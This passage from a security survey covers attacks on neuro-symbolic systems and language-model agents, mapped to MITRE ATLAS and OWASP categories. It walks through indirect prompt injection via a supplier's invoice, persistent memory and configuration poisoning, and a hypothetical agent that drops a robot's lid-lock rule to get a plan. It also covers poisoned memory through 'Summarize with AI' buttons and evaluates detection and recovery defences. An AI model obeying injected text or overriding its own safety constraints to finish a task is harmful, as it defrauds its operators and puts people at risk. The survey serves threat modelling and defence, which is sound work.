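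This works like the Post-it backdoor, with a rule in place of altered weights, so tests on ordinary roads would find nothing.

Suppose the false rule classifies any sign above a board with a dark upper half and a bright lower half as a 50 km/h speed limit. The attacker puts such a board under a stop sign. The network is intact and correctly classifies the sign as "stop". The outcome then depends on how the engineers have connected the network and the symbolic part.

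| Wiring | What the symbolic program can do | Consequence at the stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only (N→S) | Record a reason for the answer | The car stops, but the explanation is wrong |
| Consistency monitoring | Raise an alarm when the answers differ | The car may pull over |
| Feedback into the decision (N→S→N) | Change the answer | The car may drive past the stop sign at 50 km/h |

A symbolic part used for **explanation only** can still do harm, because people act on explanations. In an experiment that Müller and colleagues describe, a symbolic program explained the class "mountain" by the presence of water, and every mountain picture in the data contained a river or a lake. An engineer could respond by adding pictures of mountains without water. If the explanation came from a rule planted by an attacker, the engineer might "correct" a network that had been right, and the rule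 would then affect the driving.

**Consistency monitoring** raises an alarm when the neural and symbolic parts disagree, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong. Müller and colleagues call for test procedures that could tell whether the network, the symbolic part or the connection between them is corrupted. Until a car has such a procedure, the cautious response is to treat every disagreement as dangerous, which lets the attacker stop the car by placing a board.

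**Feedback into the decision** carries the greatest risk because a false rule can override a correct prediction by the network. This happens more easily when the system gives more weight to the rules.

### Scene relations as a defence

*LOGICDEF* (Yang, Kerce and Fekri, 2022) describes a defence that uses rules to help classify objects. In one example, a patch on a picture of a train makes a classifier label it a cat. But the object has doors and windows and stands on tracks, which suggests a train. The program represents such relations as a scene graph, a network of objects and the connections between them. It learns some rules from labelled scenes and takes others from ConceptNet, a public collection of common-sense facts.

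The program multiplies the network's score for each class by e^(20*s*), where *s* is the total confidence of the rules that support that class. A rule's confidence is the share of its past conclusions that were correct. The program then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Yang and colleagues tested this on photographs of objects from 150 classes. The attacker covered up to 20% of an object with a patch computed separately for that object. Even without an attack, the classifier was right only 36.1% of the time, partly because the photographs contain labelling errors. The table gives the overall accuracy.

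| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack, classifier without rules | 36.1% |
| Attack, classifier trained on attacked pictures | 15.2% |
| Attack, ConceptNet rules only, relations found by a program | 29.5% |
| Attack, all rules, relations found by a program | 31.6% |
| Attack, all rules, relations labelled by people | 34.9% |

Yang and colleagues report that the defence preserves 97% of the original accuracy when it uses relations labelled by people, but a car does not have those labels. With relations found by a program, it preserves about 88%, compared with 42% for training on attacked pictures.

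The main results do not show how much of this gain came from undoing the attack, because they omit the accuracy of the undefended classifier under attack and the accuracy with rules on clean pictures. The second figure matters because the rules also supply new information. For buildings, the attacked classifier with rules and labelled relations was right 80.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the classifier alone on clean pictures. The attack cannot have improved the classifier, so the rules must have corrected some of its ordinary mistakes.

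The attacker also did not account for the rules. Yang and colleagues allowed the patch to disturb the scene graph by accident but excluded attacks aimed at it. They also gave the program the correct outline of every object. An attacker who knew about the defence could patch the doors and windows as well, because the same classifier labels them. The attacker could also choose a wrong answer that satisfies the same rules, since, as Yang and colleagues mention, birds and aeroplanes both have wings and tails.

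That second option is a problem for the sign recogniser. Stop signs and speed limit signs both stand on poles beside roads, so rules about their surroundings may fit either. The test data has a single "sign" class, so the experiment does not measure how often one type of sign is mistaken for another, which is the confusion that matters most for a car. A rule based on a map of junctions would be more useful than one based on poles.

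Under the same formula, a planted false rule with a confidence of 0.9 would, if it applied, multiply the score of the attacker's class by e¹⁸, or about 66 million. That is enough to reverse the decision even if the network gives that class a probability 10,000 times lower than the correct one. A true rule of equal confidence in favour of "stop" would cancel the effect, but a second false rule would restore it. The defence is limited to the 15 classes that look most like the object, so the attacker probably couldn't get a stop sign classified as a train, though another traffic sign would be easier.

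Hakim and colleagues report that KnowGraph, which adds weighted logical rules to a graph neural network, was tested on data unlike its training data and scored 91.2% on a measure of how reliably a system ranks positive cases above negative ones. They also say that standardised evaluation in this field is at an early stage. The KnowGraph result is encouraging, but the test involved no attacker, and an attacker would search for the cases that the rules handle badly.

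### Proofs against small changes

Like the guarantees for graph neural networks, formal verification aims to prove that no change up to a given size can alter a result, however much the attacker knows. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) applied it to two networks connected to a set of rules.

Both networks receive the same picture from a car's camera. One estimates whether there is a red light and whether there is a car in front. The other chooses between accelerating and braking. The rules state that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and that it must do exactly one of the two actions. The system calculates the probability that the rules hold:

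P(brake) + P(accelerate) × P(no red light) × P(no car in front).

If the networks give 70% for braking, 30% for accelerating, 60% for a red light and 80% for a car in front, the result is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724.

To verify a picture, Manginas and colleagues let every pixel value change by at most *ε*. They carry the lowest and highest possible values through both networks and then through the formula. If the lowest possible result is above 0.5, no change within *ε* can make the system violate the rules. The method takes only about 0.09 seconds per picture because it uses approximate limits. These can be wider than the true ones, so a picture that fails verification may still be safe.

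| Largest change per pixel (*ε*) | Pictures verified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

These changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, even a change of 0.001 is only about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255. The attack on a planner's goal picture described earlier changed pixels by up to 4 levels, roughly 16 times as much. A sticker changes some pixels far more, so the proofs don't cover stickers.

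The proofs also cover consistency with the rules, not whether the decision is correct. Suppose the light is red, but an attack makes one network assign only 10% probability to a red light and 10% to a car in front, while the other assigns 90% to accelerating. The formula yields 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.829, so the rules appear to hold and the car drives through the red light. A rule can expose an error in one network only if the other is still right, which is less likely when both receive the same altered picture.

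In a second test, a network read handwritten digits and a symbolic program added them up. The addition gave no protection against misread digits, because any digits give a valid sum. With *ε* at 0.001, Manginas and colleagues verified 90.60% of sums with two digits, 86.11% with three, 81.21% with four and 76.67% with five. These results are close to the 90.6%, 86.3%, 82.1% and 78.2% expected if each digit had an independent 95.2% chance of passing. To work as a check, a symbolic part needs information that the network's answer can contradict, such as a map.

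### Whether a checker can make matters worse

Müller and colleagues consider rational reconstruction more robust than the other hybrid methods they studied. They argue that if the checker misses an attack, the system is no worse off than the network alone. The "only conceivable aggravation" they see is that an attacker could manipulate the checker to hide an attack on the network, which they expect to be difficult.

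Their own example of a planted rule contradicts this. The network reads the stop sign correctly, so without the checker the attacker's board would have no effect. With consistency monitoring, the board may force the car to pull over, and with feedback it may send the car past the stop sign. The attacker doesn't need to attack the network, and the rules make the job easier because they are readable and general.

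The argument holds for the car's immediate behaviour if the checker only explains. It also holds if nobody can tamper with the checker and it never raises a false alarm, but Yang and colleagues found that even rules that nobody has tampered with can lower accuracy. When their program considered all classes, incomplete scene graphs led to false matches, so they restricted it to the most similar classes. In the earlier experiment with language-model agents, adding a search guided by a value function also reduced robustness when the attack reached that function.

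A designer can limit the damage by letting the checker change decisions in one direction only. At a junction, it could be allowed to change "drive on" to "stop" but never the reverse. The planted rule could then no longer send the car past a stop sign, although a similar rule could still make it stop where it should not. An unnecessary stop is acceptable on a quiet street but can cause a crash on a motorway, so the designer has to set the safe direction for each kind of road.

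## Adapting patterns to language-model systems and agents

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model inside a program that passes the model's requests to other software, returns the results and repeats this until the task is finished. An agent gives an attacker more opportunities than a sign recogniser does, because it reads text from strangers, keeps notes and may be able to send e-mails or spend money.

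### The parts of an agent

Suppose a small company uses an agent to handle its invoices. An attacker might target any of these parts:

- The **model** is the neural network. Its weights normally stay fixed while the agent is in use.
- The **context** is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output.
- **Retrieval** searches the company's documents, such as its contracts, and adds matching passages to the context.
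- **Memory** consists of notes that the agent keeps between sessions, such as "Pay invoices up to €500 without asking."
- **Tools** are programs that the agent can call, such as the company's e-mail and its bank's payment service.
- **Instructions and configuration** are files that set the agent's role, its rules, the tools it may use and the times at which it runs.

In Müller and colleagues' terms, the model is an N-module and the context is its input. Retrieved passages, notes, tool results and instructions all enter the context, so an attacker can use any of them to manipulate the input.

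### Text that becomes an instruction

Indirect prompt injection applies the generic pattern of input manipulation (MHI) to text. A sticker on a stop sign can make an image recogniser choose the wrong label, but it cannot give the recogniser a new task. A language model, by contrast, may receive a company's rules, a user's request and a supplier's invoice as one sequence of text, and any sentence in it can affect what the model does next. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to follow the marks, but training only makes the model more likely to do so.

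For the invoice agent, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. A dishonest supplier adds a sentence to an invoice that tells the agent to approve the payment (MHI).
2. The e-mail tool fetches the invoice and correctly passes on its text.
3. The model treats the sentence as an instruction and requests the payment.
4. The program calls the payment service (MHO).

The attack is indirect because the supplier reaches the agent only through a document that the agent will read, never through the agent's own interface. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues demonstrated the attack against real applications in 2023.

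A programmer can fix a similar flaw in Barnum and Sethi's web form by defining what counts as a valid username. This approach doesn't work for invoices, because legitimate invoices also contain instructions, such as "Please pay within 30 days".

MITRE's catalogue for AI, ATLAS, has separate entries for different routes into the context. In RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070), the attacker places text among the documents that retrieval searches. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099) covers documents that a tool fetches, as in the invoice example. In AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110), the tool itself is malicious or compromised. On 31 July 2026, MITRE added three sub-techniques to this last entry, each with its own maturity level:

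- **Definition and Instructions** ("Demonstrated"): the attacker hides instructions in the description that tells the model how to use the tool. This can influence the agent even if it never calls the tool.
- **Implementation** ("Realized", the label for techniques seen in real attacks): the tool's code does something extra, such as sending a hidden copy of every e-mail to the attacker.
- **Runtime Response** ("Feasible"): the tool returns results with instructions mixed in.

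Code hidden in a tool works even if the model ignores every malicious instruction, so a filter for suspicious text would not stop it. Inspecting the tool's code would not stop a dishonest supplier who puts malicious instructions in an invoice, because the tool that delivers the invoice works correctly.

### What changes while the weights stay fixed

Müller and colleagues assume that nobody can change a trained network during operation, which rules out one of the 24 candidate attacks on a hybrid system. Fixed weights do not rule out such an attack on an agent, because text saved in its memory can change how it behaves later. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains an instruction to remember that the supplier is trusted, and the agent saves this to memory. The company deletes the invoice the next day, but the note remains. Three weeks later, the note enters the context again and the agent pays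 a false bill.

The supplier manipulated the input once, but the effect lasts as long as the note. The delayed effect resembles data poisoning, although no training took place. Müller and colleagues define the N-module's model to include any auxiliary data the module stores. Under this definition, the planted note is a manipulation of the model (MHM) during operation, so the excluded candidate must be considered again. A defender who compared the weights with a backup would not detect the note.

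ATLAS covers these changes in two main entries. In the July 2026 version, MITRE describes AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) as manipulating an agent's context to "persistently change the behavior of the target agent". Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) covers changes to the agent's files, including its main instructions, knowledge sources, tool settings and security controls. Zenity says both entries belong to a group of 14 techniques and sub-techniques that it adapted with MITRE from its own list of attacks on agents.

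The entries differ in how long the change lasts and whom it affects:

| Entry | How long the change lasts | Who else it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Context poisoning: Thread (AML.T0080.001) | The rest of the conversation, which may span several sessions | Other people in a shared channel |
| Context poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) | Future conversations | Anyone who relies on the same memory |
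| Modified configuration (AML.T0081) | Beyond the life of a single agent | Every agent that shares the configuration |

Starting a new conversation would remove a poisoned thread but not a poisoned note, and deleting the note would not repair a modified configuration file. MITRE also labels each technique by platform. It labels context poisoning for both generative and agentic AI, and modified configuration for agentic AI only. These labels restore some of the information that Müller and colleagues lost by omitting the "context description" field from their template.

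Microsoft (2026) reports a growing number of attempts to poison assistants' memory for advertising. Companies put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. A click opens the user's assistant with a prepared prompt that tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The prompt arrives as if the user had written it, so a defence that treats only fetched documents as untrusted would miss it.

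In July, MITRE still rated context poisoning "Demonstrated", not "Realized". That rating looks out of date after Microsoft's February report, unless MITRE requires evidence that the attempts Microsoft reported succeeded.

MITRE has also used ATLAS to study incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team mapped the incidents to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. If several attacks depend on the same technique, blocking it could stop all of them.

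### A planted note in several catalogues

OWASP (2025) released a separate top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. It begins with Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), in which attackers change an agent's goals through its natural-language input, as Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises it. The next three entries concern misused tools, abused identities and privileges, and supply chains. Auth0 lists the remaining six:

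- Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05)
- Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06)
- Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07)
- Cascading Failures (ASI08), in which one fault spreads through a network of agents
- Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09)
- Rogue Agents (ASI10)

The supplier's attack could fall under several of these categories. It is goal hijacking if the sentence redirects the agent's current task, and memory poisoning if the agent stores the note. If the agent later persuades an employee to approve a suspicious payment, the attack also exploits human trust.

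OWASP's ASI06 is broader than the ATLAS entry for memory because it also covers document collections and the current context. An analyst mapping ASI06 to ATLAS therefore has to choose among RAG Poisoning, Memory and Thread. OWASP has no entry named for modified configuration.

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) briefly compares how different frameworks treat such changes. ATLAS places memory poisoning under Persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold. OWASP lists it as a numbered risk. Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures pairs it with controls for protecting memory. MAESTRO, a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent into layers and spreads these threats across them, so an analyst has no single place to look.

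Elzer and colleagues summarise a taxonomy by Tamuka and colleagues that divides attacks on language-model agents into five classes: instruction hijacking, harmful outputs and actions, information leaks, exhausted resources, and disguised inputs. None of these classes is specific to lasting changes. The planted note would count as instruction hijacking, as would an instruction that affects only one answer.

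### Self-state attacks

Chen and colleagues also fully adapt the patterns to agents that run on a user's own machine. They use "self-state" for the stored files that shape an agent's later behaviour, whatever the files are called. A self-state attack changes these files through the agent's own permissions.

In their threat model, the attacker has no access to the machine and can only place content where the agent will read it. They assume that prompt injection has succeeded and study what the operating system can still do. This is a form of the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone tricks a privileged program into misusing its authority. Müller and colleagues recommend authentication for many of their patterns, but it cannot solve this problem because the harmful change comes from the genuine agent.

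Chen and colleagues express the difficulty formally. Let *a* be a change that the attacker causes, *ℓ* a legitimate change to the same file, and π the information a defence uses about a change, such as who made it, which file it affected and what kind of operation it was. If

π(*a*) = π(*ℓ*),

then a defence that uses only this information has to treat both changes alike. In the invoice agent's memory, for example, changing €500 to €900 might be an attack or the owner's wish. Both changes replace one character in the same file, and the file stays the same size.

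#### Four axes and 23 cells

They classify the attacks on four axes. The examples here apply the axes to the invoice agent.

| Axis | Values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Memory, instructions, configuration | The note about the €500 limit |
| Mechanism | Modify, add, delete, deny access | Making the rules unreadable, so that the agent may run without them |
| Granularity | Whole file, large change, about one line, at most 4 bytes | Changing €500 to €900 |
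| Timing | Once, in busy periods, in quiet periods, many small changes over a long time | Raising the limit a little each week |

For one timing pattern, the other three axes give 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 combinations. Chen and colleagues exclude those that do not apply, such as adding a few words by replacing the whole file. That leaves 23 combinations: 9 for memory, 9 for instructions and 5 for configuration. Each combination can apply to more than one file, so the catalogue contains 43 concrete operations.

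The catalogue covers 23 cells, but Chen and colleagues do not report how many of these their 55 attack runs tested. They counted an operation as tested only if it had a run. All the runs used the single-event timing pattern, so they do not cover an attacker who raises the limit a little each week.

#### The mapping to older catalogues

Each of three existing catalogues contributes one aspect of a cell:

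| Catalogue | Aspect | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | What the attacker changes | Memory (AML.T0080.000), context poisoning for instructions (AML.T0080), modified configuration (AML.T0081) |
| ATT&CK | Operation on the file | Stored Data Manipulation, File Deletion, File and Directory Permissions Modification, Impair Defenses |
| OWASP's earlier list of agent threats | Consequence for the agent | Memory Poisoning, Identity Spoofing, Intent Breaking, Tool Misuse, Privilege Compromise |

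Combining the three is useful because none of them describes the whole attack. ATT&CK covers deleting a file but not that an agent could lose its spending rules as a result. The ATLAS entries describe the effect on the agent but do not distinguish rewriting a file from changing a single digit.

Chen and colleagues promise a full mapping for each cell, but their appendix lists the files that belong to each cell, not the catalogue entries. They also place instructions under context poisoning, which is debatable because MITRE's entry for modified configuration explicitly includes changes to the system prompt, the text that contains an agent's main instructions.

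The catalogues also keep changing. MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic in April 2026 and added AI-focused techniques in version 20, dated October 2026. A mapping that does not record version numbers soon becomes hard to check.

#### What the operating system could do

In 35 of the 55 attack runs, planted text led the model to make a lasting change to its files. In the other 20, Chen and colleagues made the change directly with the agent's permissions. They selected runs in which the attack had taken effect, so the counts don't measure how often prompt injection succeeds.

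For prevention, six ways of altering a memory file were tested against five protections. Two versions of a read-only setting left two or three of the six open. The three stricter protections blocked all six, but also blocked an update the operator had approved.

For **detection**, they compared nine methods on the attacks and on 60 ordinary sessions. The table gives six of them.

| Method | What it looks for | Attacks it could assess | Attacks flagged | Ordinary sessions flagged |
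|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Changed files | 55 | 52 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Changes that match fixed rules | 55 | 43 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of requests to the operating system | 55 | 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Unusual connections between programs and files | 41 | 35 | 35 of 47 |
| Statistical model for each kind of work | Unusual size or timing of a change | 23 | 20 | 7 of 60 |
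| Decision tree | Learned combinations of size, timing and similar features | 23 | 15 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE flagged all 32 ordinary sessions in which the agent had changed its own files and none of the 28 others, because it detects changes whether or not an attack caused them. At the same rate, it would raise about 533 false alarms in 1,000 ordinary sessions. The decision tree would raise about 50, but it caught only 15 of 55 attacks (27%), if the 32 it could not assess count as missed. The false-alarm rates are rough because the 60 ordinary sessions come from only 20 scenarios.

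Better records alone would not solve the problem. In 21 attacks and 21 matching clean runs, the operating system could always identify the changed file and trace the change to the agent, but this information did not distinguish the attacks from the clean runs.

**Recovery** depended most on where the backups were stored. An attacker acting through the agent could destroy backups that the agent's user account could reach, but not protected ones. Protected backups restored the files in all eight attacks tested. Someone still has to choose a backup from before the attack, and restoring it discards legitimate changes made after the backup was made.

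Chen and colleagues recommend treating an update to the agent's own files as a separate decision. For example, the agent could propose a note, and another program could check it before saving it. Having a person decide instead might add little work, since the agents averaged only 1.28 changes per ordinary session. But a tired employee might approve a change to €900 as readily as one to €500.

The results come from one simplified implementation of an OpenClaw-style agent and four kinds of work. The exact rates may differ for other agents or kinds of work, but the formal argument applies to any defence that receives the same information for a harmful change as for a legitimate one.

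### Weaknesses that combine across layers

A defender who rates each attack separately may dismiss one that another attack makes possible. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), examine this problem in compound AI systems, which combine several models with other software and often run on different types of hardware. They divide these systems into application, software and hardware layers, and attackers into four levels of access:

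- **Remote software access:** the attacker can only use the system from outside, for example by sending it text.
- **Privileged software access:** the attacker has an administrator's control of the operating system or similar software.
- **Digital hardware access:** the attacker can observe or influence the hardware through commands, for example by renting part of the same cloud computer.
- **Physical hardware access:** the attacker has the machine itself.

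In one example, an attacker uses prompt injection to exploit a bug in a software library. The bug causes repeated access to memory next to the model's weights, and this alters the weights through the Rowhammer effect. The model then misclassifies objects.

In the attack-pattern template, each step's consequence meets a prerequisite for the next. A company might rule out Rowhammer because outsiders cannot run programs on its computers. In the combined attack, however, the attacker only needs to send text, and the company's own software carries out the remaining steps. The attack also violates the assumption that a model's weights stay fixed during operation.

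Combining steps makes the attack harder, because every step has to work. If four steps each had an independent 50% chance of success, the whole attack would succeed about 6% of the time. Fixing the library bug would stop this particular chain even if the model remained open to prompt injection. Banerjee and colleagues offer the chain as an illustration, so it shows a possible route and not a measured risk.

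Combined attacks also affect the results on self-state. Chen and colleagues assume that the core of the operating system is trustworthy and that the agent cannot reach the protected backups. An attacker who used prompt injection to exploit a bug and gain administrator access could violate both assumptions.

### An agent that calls a symbolic solver

The distinction between sequential and entangled systems is still useful for an agent that calls a symbolic solver, but it describes a single run better than it describes the agent's design. This conclusion comes from applying the definitions by Müller and colleagues, not from an experiment.

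Suppose an agent uses the delivery robot's planner as a tool. A user asks in ordinary language for a delivery, the model writes the problem in PDDL, the planner returns a plan, and the model explains it to the user. If the agent calls the planner only once, the run has three sequential steps (N→S→N), as in GraphRAG.

If the planner finds no solution, the model may rewrite the problem and try again. Each part then depends on the other's output, so the run becomes entangled. The designer may not know in advance when this will happen, because the model decides while running whether to call the planner again.

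An attacker could trigger the loop by falsely reporting that the robot's lid is jammed open. The robot may drive only with a locked lid, so the planner would find no solution. To complete the delivery, the language model might remove this requirement and call the planner again. The planner would then return a valid plan for the altered problem, and the robot would carry the parcel in an unlocked box. The attacker would have changed the domain model without access to its file.

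Denying the agent write access to the domain model would block this attack route. The agent could still describe a delivery incorrectly, but it could not change the rules for carrying one out.

Memory can also connect runs that are sequential on their own. If the agent saves a note that the lid is jammed, this false report can affect every later delivery, even if the agent calls the planner only once per delivery. An analyst who classified each session separately would miss this connection.

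## How to adapt a catalogue to a new system

An analyst can adapt a catalogue to a system that it does not cover in seven steps:

1. Draw the data flow, once for the training phase and once for operation.
2. Mark every point that an outsider can read or change, and name the outsider.
3. List the candidate patterns for each input, model and output.
4. Strike out the impossible candidates and write down why they are impossible.
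5. Follow each remaining change along the connections to see what else it alters.
6. Fill in the attack-pattern template.
7. Rank the attacks by risk.

The steps apply the scheme by Müller and colleagues within threat modelling, in which engineers look for possible attacks while designing a system. Threat modellers also usually start from a data flow diagram. In STRIDE, a widely used method from Microsoft, they check each element of the diagram for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, consider STRIDE insufficient for the new risks of generative AI, so the analyst also needs other sources of candidate attacks.

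### A warehouse robot

Suppose a warehouse uses robots to fetch goods. A camera on each robot photographs the aisle ahead, and a neural network labels the picture "clear", "blocked" or "person". The robot sends the label over Wi-Fi to a rule-based route planner, which runs on an office computer and directs all the robots. The planner has a map of the aisles and two rules. No robot may enter an aisle that contains a person, and an aisle that a robot reports as blocked stays closed for ten minutes.

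The data flow has two parts in training and one in operation:

- **Training, network:** photographs with labels → training program → weights
- **Training, planner:** floor plan → engineer → map and rules
- **Operation:** picture → network → label → planner → route → robot

During operation, the planner also receives customers' orders. It sends nothing back to the network, so the system is sequential (N→S).

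Three groups of outsiders can reach parts of the system. A labelling firm receives the training photographs and returns them with labels. Visitors, such as delivery drivers, can walk along the aisles and use the Wi-Fi, which carries labels and routes without encryption. Customers can place orders on a website. The analyst leaves out employees of the warehouse and of the robots' supplier, and records that decision because including them would produce a different list.

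Larger systems need more boundaries between zones with different privileges. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) divides a healthcare system that uses a language model into eight such zones, including one each for users, outside resources, model management and logs.

### Pruning the list

A system with one neural and one symbolic module has 24 candidates. The six generic patterns omit flooding, so the analyst adds a flooding candidate for each module, for a total of 26. The table shows the first 24 and the decision on each. The network's label is also an input to the planner, but the table lists it only once.

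| Target | Change in training | Copy in training | Change in operation | Copy in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures (in training, with labels) | Keep | Keep | Keep | Out: pictures never leave the robot |
| Weights | Out: supplier's server | Out: supplier's server | Out: only a technician can replace them | Out: encrypted disk |
| Network's answers | Out: supplier's server | Out: supplier's server | Keep | Keep |
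| Orders | Out: planner not running | Out: planner not running | Keep | Out: customers see only their own |
| Map and rules | Out: supplier's server | Out: supplier's server | Out: manager's password | Out: manager's password |
| Routes | Out: planner not running | Out: planner not running | Keep | Keep |

The analyst removes flooding the network from the list because no outsider can make a camera take more pictures. Flooding the planner stays on the list, since a customer's program could submit thousands of orders. Nine of the 26 candidates remain.

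Each reason in the table is a claim about the warehouse that someone can check and that may later become false, for example if the supplier starts sending new weights over the internet.

Missing documentation is not a good enough reason to mark an attack as inapplicable. Karagjaur (2025), in *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, collected 13 classes of attack with 24 variants from 45 sources and applied them to the language model Mistral Small 3.1. Karagjaur found documentation for fine-tuning the model but not for its original training, and therefore judged threats to the training system inapplicable. "Unknown" would have been a better entry, because the developer did use a training system and an attacker may know more about it than the analyst does.

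Karagjaur also rated jailbreaks as less applicable because the developer offers safety measures, then tested one of those measures. Of 73 text prompts, 57 produced harmful output without the safety setting and 51 with it. A countermeasure can lower an attack's rank, but it doesn't justify removing the attack from the catalogue.

Threats excluded because they are out of scope also need their own label. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool that lists known threats to the components in an engineer's diagram. The paper describes a trial with a law firm that was considering a language model for drafting objection letters. The tool listed six threats to the confidentiality of customer data. An architect removed those that arise during model development, because nobody would train the model on this data,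 and three remained: leaks through the prompt, leaks through the output and theft from the customer database.

The team then left theft from the database out of scope because the firm already faced that threat, though it was still possible. Connecting a new program to an old database can open a new route into it, so an analyst should reconsider such threats after tracing the connections.

Analysts who start from only one catalogue can miss attacks that it omits. Kiribuchi and colleagues describe five attacks that they did not find in ATLAS, including property inference (learning general facts about the training data) and prompt stealing. They also found no NIST entry for code injection or adversarial fine-tuning.

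### Following and ranking the effects

An attacker at one of the nine remaining points can still affect targets that the analyst struck out. A visitor cannot log in and edit the map, but can put a box in front of a robot. The network correctly outputs "blocked", and the planner closes the aisle for ten minutes even if the visitor removes the box after two seconds. The visitor has indirectly changed the planner's model without needing the manager's password.

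Three other excluded attacks become possible in the same way. The labelling firm can alter the weights by returning false labels. A visitor who photographs the aisles and records the network's answers can train a substitute network. Someone who records enough routes can reconstruct much of the map.

For longer chains, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses attack–defence trees. Each tree has the attacker's goal at the root, the ways of reaching it as branches, and countermeasures attached to the steps they block. The paper's example comes from healthcare, but analysts can substitute their own goals, assets and components. In the warehouse, the goal "delay deliveries" could have separate branches for the box, a forged label and a flood of orders.

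The next table ranks the nine attacks. The ratings are invented and run from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

| Attack | Outsider | Effect | Ease | Harm | Ease × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forge a label | Visitor | The planner sends a robot into an aisle where someone is standing | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Forge a route | Visitor | The robot drives where the visitor chooses | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Put a box in front of a robot | Visitor | The planner closes the aisle | 3 | 2 | 6 |
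| Flood the planner with orders | Customer | The robots wait for routes | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Mislabel training photographs | Labelling firm | The network overlooks people in certain clothes | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy training photographs | Labelling firm | Pictures of staff and stock leak | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Order many goods from one aisle | Customer | The robots crowd into the aisle | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Record routes | Visitor | A competitor learns the map and which goods sell | 2 | 1 | 2 |
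| Record labels | Visitor | The visitor can train a substitute network | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The multiplication gives a closed aisle the same score as a possible injury, so the warehouse may decide to put injuries first regardless of score. The table also shows that the single most helpful measure would be encrypting and authenticating the Wi-Fi messages, which would address four of the nine attacks, including the first two.

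The ease ratings are the least certain part. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also bases risk on probability and impact, but describes probability as hard to estimate. Analysts have to rely on special tests, records of known incidents or expert judgement.

Severity ratings from a catalogue also need to be reassessed for the new system. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rates an attack that wastes a language model's computing time as more severe in a specific scenario than in its general list. The attacker needs high privileges in the general version but none in the scenario.

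Some analysts express risk in money. For the law firm, von der Assen and colleagues asked for the lowest and highest plausible number of incidents and the loss from each, then ran 100,000 simulations. The estimate for lost customers was up to five incidents in ten years, each costing 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs. The simulation gave a middle value of about 1.82 million francs, but the midpoints of the two ranges multiply to only 750,000 (2.5 × 300,000). The paper does not explain the gap, and it describes the results as annual although the estimates cover ten years. A firm should check the calculation before basing a decision on this seemingly precise result.

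### One completed pattern

The table fills in the template for the box.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and classification | Closing an aisle with a brief obstacle; manipulation of the network's input (MHI) during operation, which indirectly manipulates the planner's model (MHM) |
| Prerequisites | Visitors can enter the aisles; the planner closes an aisle for ten minutes after a single report |
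| Description | Wait for a robot, put a box in its path, remove the box when the robot turns away, repeat in another aisle |
| Method of attack | A real object in front of the camera |
| Motivation and consequences | All robots avoid the aisle and take longer routes; the attacker may want to delay deliveries |
| Skill or knowledge | Low; the attacker only has to notice that robots stay away afterwards |
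| Resources | A box and a visitor's pass |
| Mitigations | Send a second robot to check; reopen the aisle when it reports "clear"; alert staff to repeated short blockages |

If the visitor needs a minute to close each aisle, including the wait for a robot, they can keep ten aisles closed at once. If aisles reopened after one minute, the visitor could keep only one closed, but the robots would keep returning to aisles that really are blocked. Training the network on manipulated pictures would not help, because the box is real and the label is correct.

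The ten-minute rule determines both the damage and the remedy. An analyst would not find this rule in a general catalogue or in a diagram that showed the planner only as a labelled box.

### What tools can find

ThreatFinderAI automates part of this work. It provides 72 symbols for drawing AI components and looks up threats to them in ATLAS and two other collections. To test it, four experts wrote a threat model of a clinical data platform and identified 44 threats. The tool's database contained 96 threats, including all 44. Seven people without security expertise then used the tool to recreate the experts' model.

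The experts judged that four of the seven participants found all the relevant threats. One of the four was a pharmacist who had struggled to identify the platform's assets. The participants' usability scores ranged from 45 to 85 out of 100 and averaged 62.

The result is encouraging for beginners but is weak evidence of accuracy. A user could have found every relevant threat by selecting every threat offered, and von der Assen and colleagues do not report how many irrelevant threats the participants selected. The study also had no comparison group working without the tool.

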